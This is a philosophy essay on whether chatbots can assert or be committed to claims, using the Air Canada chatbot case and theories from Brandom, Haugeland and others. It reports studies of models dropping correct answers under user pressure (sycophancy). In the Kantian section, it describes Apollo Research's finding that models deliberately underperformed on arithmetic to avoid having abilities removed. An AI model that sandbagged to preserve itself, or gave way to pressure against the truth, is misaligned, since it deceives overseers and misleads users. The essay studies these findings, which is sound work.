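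Language models raise a further problem that Baker's computers didn't, because a model can write "I" for a detective in a story, for a user whose next message it predicts, or for the assistant character that developers have trained it to produce. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect the states they report with the assistant in particular, but there is some evidence that they do. Macar and colleagues found that models detected injections best when answering as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after its later training. After that training, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared in the lens while the model was still reading a user's message. When the model played another character, the lens readout marked its replies as fictional.

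Baker grants for the sake of argument that computers can have internal states with propositional content, but she denies that anything without a first-person perspective can form an intention. Asserting and promising require intentions, so on her view a computer can't do either, whatever its sentences mean.

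## Whether a chatbot can be committed to what it says

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which was that the airline didn't accept such claims after travel. Moffatt applied within a week, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

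Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He answered that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.)

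The ruling settles that the airline had to pay, but not whether the chatbot asserted anything. If an employee had told Moffatt the same thing by telephone, the airline would presumably also have had to pay, but the employee would have made a false claim and would have had to defend it or take it back. In Moffatt's case, a human representative took the claim back, admitting by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and adding that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The chatbot could be committed to the claim only if it could do at least some of this itself.

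### Keeping score on a chatbot

One of Brandom's scorekeepers could test whether a chatbot that outputs the false 90-day rule is committed to it. If the chatbot later outputs that no claim can be made after departure, it should register the conflict. If asked for a reason, it should cite something that supports the rule. If the customer pastes in the page that contradicts the rule, it should withdraw the rule and anything it had inferred from it, such as the size of the refund. But it should not withdraw the rule if the customer merely insists that the limit is 180 days.

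A chatbot could pass the test of withdrawing refuted claims just by always giving way when challenged, and the test of resisting pressure just by never giving way. A better test is whether it gives way to good reasons more often than to bad ones.

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten language models seven classification tasks and then challenged their answers with questions like "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate, by an average of 17%. The challenges contained no evidence, so these results are strong evidence that the models weren't committed to their answers. If a person changed her answer nearly half the time when asked if she was sure, we would think she had been guessing.

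In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues disputed the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions in mathematics and medicine, and distinguished good changes of answer from bad ones. The models adopted the challenger's view in about 58% of cases, going from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% and from right to wrong in 15%. The researchers counted both kinds of change as sycophancy, but a scorekeeper wouldn't, because a speaker should change a wrong answer when given a good reason to. Rebuttals that included a citation produced the highest rate of changes from right to wrong. Giving way to a citation is a little more forgivable than giving way to "Are you sure?", since a citation is normally some reason to reconsider.

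Developers have since replaced all these models, so current rates may be quite different. Preference training probably contributes to the problem, because people often like replies that agree with them.

Muhammad (2026) describes a much smaller test in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, published in a student philosophy journal. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose, that AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency, and that regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider using harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted that these concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, arguing that governments regulate social media and dating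 apps rather than banning them. It didn't explain why regulation is the right response to exploitation in any of these cases.

Finally, Muhammad told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. It agreed that this would conflict with its claim about comfort, and that severe and widespread harm would make a ban easier to defend. But it never stated that the earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model is better at describing how a reasoner should revise a view than at revising its own.

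One conversation with one model can't support much, and Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow. The verdict on the last reply also seems harsh. Nobody had shown the model any studies, and a careful person might also have answered conditionally. A model that withdrew its claims whenever a user described contrary evidence would do badly in experiments like those of Laban and Fanous. A fairer test would give the model a real study to read and then check whether it still relied on the claim about comfort.

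### Speaking as a kind of action

Some philosophers think that even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't make a chatbot a speaker. One argument starts from the speech act theory of J. L. Austin and John Searle, which treats asserting and promising as actions. According to this argument, acting requires an intention, and a language model has no intentions, so it can't assert anything.

Baker argued that computers lack intentions because they lack a first-person perspective. A Kantian can argue for the same conclusion from the difference between a mechanism and an organism. Kant pointed out in 1790 that a watch doesn't repair itself or produce other watches, and that its purpose comes from the watchmaker. Even a single-celled organism builds and maintains its own parts, so survival is its own goal. If only a being with goals of its own can intend anything, then a language model, like a watch,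 has no intentions.

This argument suggests a useful test. When an airline employee gives a customer the wrong rule, we can ask whether she made a mistake or meant to deceive. When a chatbot does the same, we can supposedly ask only whether it malfunctioned. But in 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that some models did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that high scores would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. "Malfunction" is a poor description of these errors, because they appeared when they would help the models keep those abilities. The Kantian can answer that whatever goal the errors served came from training. That may be true, but people's goals also come partly from evolution and upbringing, so the Kantian still has to explain what makes a goal one's own.

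Another difficulty for the Kantian position is that language models find their own means to an end, which Kant thought possible only for a being that could also set its own ends. For example, nobody programs a model to work out which noun "it" stands for, but training produces components that do this. If one ability can exist without the other, it is harder to be confident that only living things can set ends.

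Following Brandom, Sparrow et al. (2025) hold in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting is an action, so only a moral agent can give reasons. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it to account for the quality of its claims either. On this view, a customer can treat a chatbot's output as evidence, as she would a thermometer reading, but she can't take the chatbot's word for it.

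Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a related argument from how models generate text. A person who promises to return a book knows what she has committed to, can later recognise that she has failed to do it, and can accept or disown the promise. According to Keshet, this requires original intentionality (he calls it "intrinsic") and an ability to take actions as one's own. The program that runs a language model often picks the next token at random, so the same request can get different answers. Keshet points out that this variation isn't choice, because randomness makes the output unpredictable without making the model its author.

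This is correct, but few people would claim that the randomness of a model's output makes it a choice. The program can also be set always to take the most probable token, which removes the randomness without settling the question. Any commitment a model has must lie in whatever makes one answer more probable than another. Keshet thinks that this is only a matter of statistical patterns, so it can't be responsiveness to reasons. This inference is like Pippin's from "caused" to "pushed". A model's probability for the 90-day rule might fall sharply when it reads the airline's actual policy and hardly at all when a customer complains. The model would then be responding to a reason in at least one ordinary sense, and describing the probabilities wouldn't refute that.

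Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers don't use sampling in training, and that the training objective encodes regularities of language, not truth. This fits next-token training, but when developers train a model on tasks with checkable answers, they sample its own attempts and reward the successful ones. This doesn't show that the model authors its answers, but it means that what people usually write is no longer the only thing shaping them.

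### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, explains the difference between people and programs by what they can do in conversation, not by their intentions. An image-captioning program that outputs "There is a tiger" when given a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm, but a person who says it can also discuss the norm. If a friend objects that the animal is a leopard, the two can compare stripes and spots, and the friend can ask who decided that the word should work that way. Such a question reached the US Supreme Court in 1893, which ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

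Linguists call the smaller corrections that people make all the time "repair". Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which people attempted repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and another in which about half of the attempts to communicate by infants aged 12 to 18 months led to repair. Correction is therefore a regular part of conversation. He suggests that a system would come closer to meaningful language if it kept its norms coherent, used them to explain itself and responded to corrections.

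Schlangen's example was a GPT-3 model, which went on describing the colour green when he asked which of two objects was green. Present chatbots are much better at repair, and will readily discuss whether a tomato is a fruit. But Schlangen gives another reason why the organisation that deploys a system must take on the system's commitments: the system can't "suffer the consequences". Better conversation doesn't change this. It was Air Canada, not its chatbot, that lost money because of the 90-day rule.

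"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" takes a stricter view, which Sambrotta (2026) explains and defends in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. Adults who correct a child treat her as having undertaken a commitment that she must now defend or revise. Developers training a model instead adjust it to reproduce statistical regularities, and human ratings only change which regularities it reproduces. The model therefore conforms to rules without following them. Arai and Tsugawa, by contrast, count a low rating as a sanction, but even if a rater means it as one, the model may not treat it as one.

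If chatbots don't assert things, their replies still need some other description. Sambrotta considers several:

- In proxy assertion, a chatbot speaks on someone's behalf, as a spokesperson does. Sambrotta objects that in most conversations with a chatbot there is no identifiable person or organisation that it speaks for.
- In proto-assertion, a chatbot partly grasps the norms, like a young child. Sambrotta replies that it responds to norms of a different kind, about which words occur together.
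- On the make-believe account, users pretend that someone is asserting things to them.

Sambrotta favours something close to make-believe, and calls chatbots' replies "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments. This account doesn't fit the Air Canada case very well. Moffatt wasn't pretending, and Rivers found that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The airline was also an obvious candidate for whom the chatbot spoke for. Proxy assertion seems the best description of that case, even if it is a poor description of a general-purpose chatbot asked about Aristotle.

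### A player who insists on the rules

John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote about artificial intelligence from the 1970s, thought that commitment required more than taking part in a social practice. His main example, in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), is chess. Suppose a player finds both her bishops on white squares, though neither is a promoted pawn. The rules don't allow this. She can look again in case she misread the board, or ask whether someone knocked it. If she can't explain the position, she has to refuse to go on. Somebody who shrugged and moved one of the bishops would not really be playing chess, even if all her own moves were legal.

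Haugeland uses the example to explain how a thought can be about something it might get wrong. The player can seem to see a position that the rules exclude. Because she won't accept it, she has to find out whether she misperceived the board, something on the board is wrong, or she misunderstood the rules. If she accepted whatever she seemed to see, nothing could show her that she had been wrong. He thought scientists do the same on a larger scale when they refuse to accept a measurement that their theory rules out, and that they may eventually have to give up the theory.

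Othello-GPT does badly by this standard. When researchers edited its internal board into positions that no legal game could reach, it still predicted moves that fit those positions. An ordinary chess program rejects illegal moves, but if a programmer changed its rules so that bishops moved like rooks, it would enforce the new rules just as strictly. A chatbot can object to an illegal move in words, and we can test whether it is insisting on anything by seeing whether it withdraws the objection when the user pushes back, even with just "Are you sure?"

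Persistence alone would not have satisfied Haugeland. He complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn", and he thought of commitment as a way of living in which something is at stake for whoever is committed. Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers do extremely well, from judgment, which also requires holding one's representations accountable to the world and caring about the difference between how one represents things and how they are. A chatbot that correctly works out a refund from the policy in its database is reckoning, whereas a clerk with judgment might notice that the policy looks out of date, and would mind giving a grieving customer the wrong answer.

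It is unclear what "minding" adds here. If it means that the clerk checks her work and corrects errors even when that is inconvenient, then a machine could do it, and researchers could find out whether it did. If it means that she feels something, the dispute is about consciousness, and we would need a separate argument that a thought must be felt to be about anything. Smith and Haugeland seem to mean more than the first and not simply the second, but neither gives a test that would distinguish what they mean from both.

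Haugeland's earlier essay "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990) helps explain why people reach such different verdicts. It places theories of intentionality on a baseball field. At first base are philosophers like Fodor, who look at how symbols inside the head relate to one another. At second are those like Dennett, who look for patterns in what a system does in its surroundings. At third are those like Sellars and Brandom, who look to the norms of a community. Browning has applied this scheme to language models. An internal map of an Othello board matters at first base, while success in a long task matters at second. Neither shows a philosopher at third base whether anyone can hold the model to what it says.

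### Commitment without caring

For Brandom, a commitment is a social status, like a debt, and a speaker can have one without caring. A man who signs a lease without reading it owes the rent whether or not he cares, and a bored employee who tells a customer the wrong rule has still asserted it. A defender of machines can therefore set aside Haugeland's demand that the speaker care and ask only whether the chatbot can do what the social practice requires.

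Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, holds that a system belongs in the space of reasons if it can offer reasons and demand them from others, and that the great complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. The title is a reply to *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (2021), which observed that people already use the outputs of recommendation systems as premises, though such systems don't quite follow the rules.

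The example of companies partly supports the defender's case. Air Canada had a duty of care to Moffatt and owed damages, though an airline has no feelings and no single point of view. We attribute commitments to it without looking for anything inside it that cares. However, the airline has money and employees who can read a complaint and change a policy, and courts can compel it to pay. Without any of these, calling it committed would be pointless. Someone could also declare a chatbot committed to the 90-day rule, but the declaration would make no difference unless the chatbot could then do something about the rule.

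The social view also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to find original intentionality in machines. If a chatbot were committed only because people agreed to treat it as committed, its claims might seem to get their content from those people. Brandom would reply that this is true of every speaker's claims. But a human speaker also keeps score on others, including the people who keep score on her. A chatbot that noticed a customer had contradicted himself and held him to what he said earlier would therefore be more impressive than one whose customers merely held it to its own claims.

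### Norms of coherence

Consistency is the easiest part of the scorekeeping test to state exactly. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model with contradictory beliefs violates a norm of rationality. A toaster can't be irrational, because no such norms apply to it. They assume that models have internal states that represent the world, and ask whether any of these are beliefs. Beliefs, unlike imaginings, are defective if they are false.

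In their view, next-token training alone doesn't produce beliefs. It gives a model's states the function of helping to predict text, and because people's writing is full of contradictions, contradictory states may serve that function very well. If developers then train the model to be truthful, its states can acquire the function of being true. Contradictory states can't all fulfill that function, so norms of coherence then apply.

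Hofweber and colleagues also define how confident a model is in a claim $p$. Suppose someone asks whether $p$ is the case, and let $a$ be the total probability of replies that agree and $d$ the total probability of replies that disagree. Then the model's confidence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{a}{a+d}.$$

If an airline's model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" when someone asks whether customers can claim after travel, its confidence that they can is 0.75 (0.6 out of a total of 0.8). Suppose its confidence that they can't is 0.45. There is a mathematical reason why the two confidences should add up to 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each confidence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false) and adding the squares.

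| Confidence in the claim and in its opposite | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whatever the airline's policy is. James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, proved in 1998 that something similar holds for every incoherent set of confidences, so a model that aims at truth has reason to avoid such sets.

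It is hard to tell how well models meet these norms. If a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have successfully learned from contradictory text. Peter Hase and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. Its probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text, which Hofweber and colleagues take as largely supporting the view that the norms have an effect. However, current methods of updating a model's beliefs fell far short of what probability theory requires. The definition of confidence also relies on the model's answers, so it won't work for a model that can lie.

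Even if coherence norms apply to a chatbot, they fall short of commitment in Brandom's sense. They would apply because training gave the chatbot's states a function, as natural selection gave one to the frog's detector, and a state can fail at its function without the chatbot being answerable to anyone. But coherence norms are enough to rebut the objection that a model's contradictions can't be mistakes because it was only supposed to predict text.

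### Which thing would be committed

Keshet observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking one in another, and he doubts that it has any way to reconcile the two claims. Whether it can is easy to test if both claims appear in the same conversation, but if they don't, it is unclear that one speaker has contradicted itself. The two conversations use the same parameters, but neither has access to the other, and it would be odd to blame a person for contradicting a twin she had never met.

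Perhaps the committed party is the chatbot within a single conversation. It could give reasons and withdraw claims, but its commitments would end when the customer closed the window. Moffatt's dispute with the airline lasted for months. To answer in February for what it told Moffatt about the 90-day rule in November, the committed party would have needed to still exist and to have a record of the conversation.

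Developers now give some systems a memory that lasts between conversations, and set others to work on a task for hours or days. Suppose such a system tells Moffatt it will submit a refund claim. If it submits the claim, checks on its progress, learns that the rule was wrong and writes to tell Moffatt so, it has kept track of a commitment over time. This is much closer to what an employee does. Other people could also hold the system to what it said by confronting it with its own record.

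Memory creates a new problem, though, because a developer can replace the underlying model and keep the stored notes. The new model would then have notes recording that "it" had promised Moffatt a claim. The commitment may survive this change, since a new employee who takes over a file can honour her predecessor's promise. But she honours it because the airline made it, which suggests that the party that remains committed is the organisation or the whole deployed system rather than the model.

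### Correction, retraining and responsibility

Air Canada planned to update its chatbot after the mistake, and a developer can retrain a language model that makes a similar one. Like punishing an employee, these changes make the error less likely to happen again, but that doesn't show that anyone is holding the system responsible. An owner adjusts a slow clock for the same reason, without holding the clock responsible.

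In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take toward a person. We can treat her as someone to manage or cure, or we can resent what she did, demand an explanation and perhaps forgive her. Only the second attitude treats her as someone who can answer for what she did. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about belief. When developers edit or retrain a model, its beliefs may change, but the model doesn't change them in response to a reason. The retrained model also usually has no record of the mistake, so it can't regard the old answer as one it once gave.

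A customer who corrects a chatbot during a conversation by writing "Your own website says the opposite" gives it a reason, and its next reply can depend on how good that reason is. Unlike a rating that a stranger submits weeks later, this is at least the right kind of exchange for holding someone responsible. It is odd that Arai and Tsugawa and their critics give so much attention to ratings when ordinary argument is the better candidate.

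We can hold someone responsible by arguing with her only if she can do more than concede the point. An employee who had misled Moffatt could also look for other customers she had told the same thing, and read the policy more carefully next time. Researchers could test whether a system with memory would do the same. They could let it make an honest mistake, show it the evidence without asking for anything, and observe whether it warned the other people it had misinformed and whether it still checked the policy a month later. If it did so for well-founded complaints and not for baseless ones, there would be a fairly good case that it had answered for what it said, although someone else would still have to pay any compensation, such as Moffatt's $650.88.
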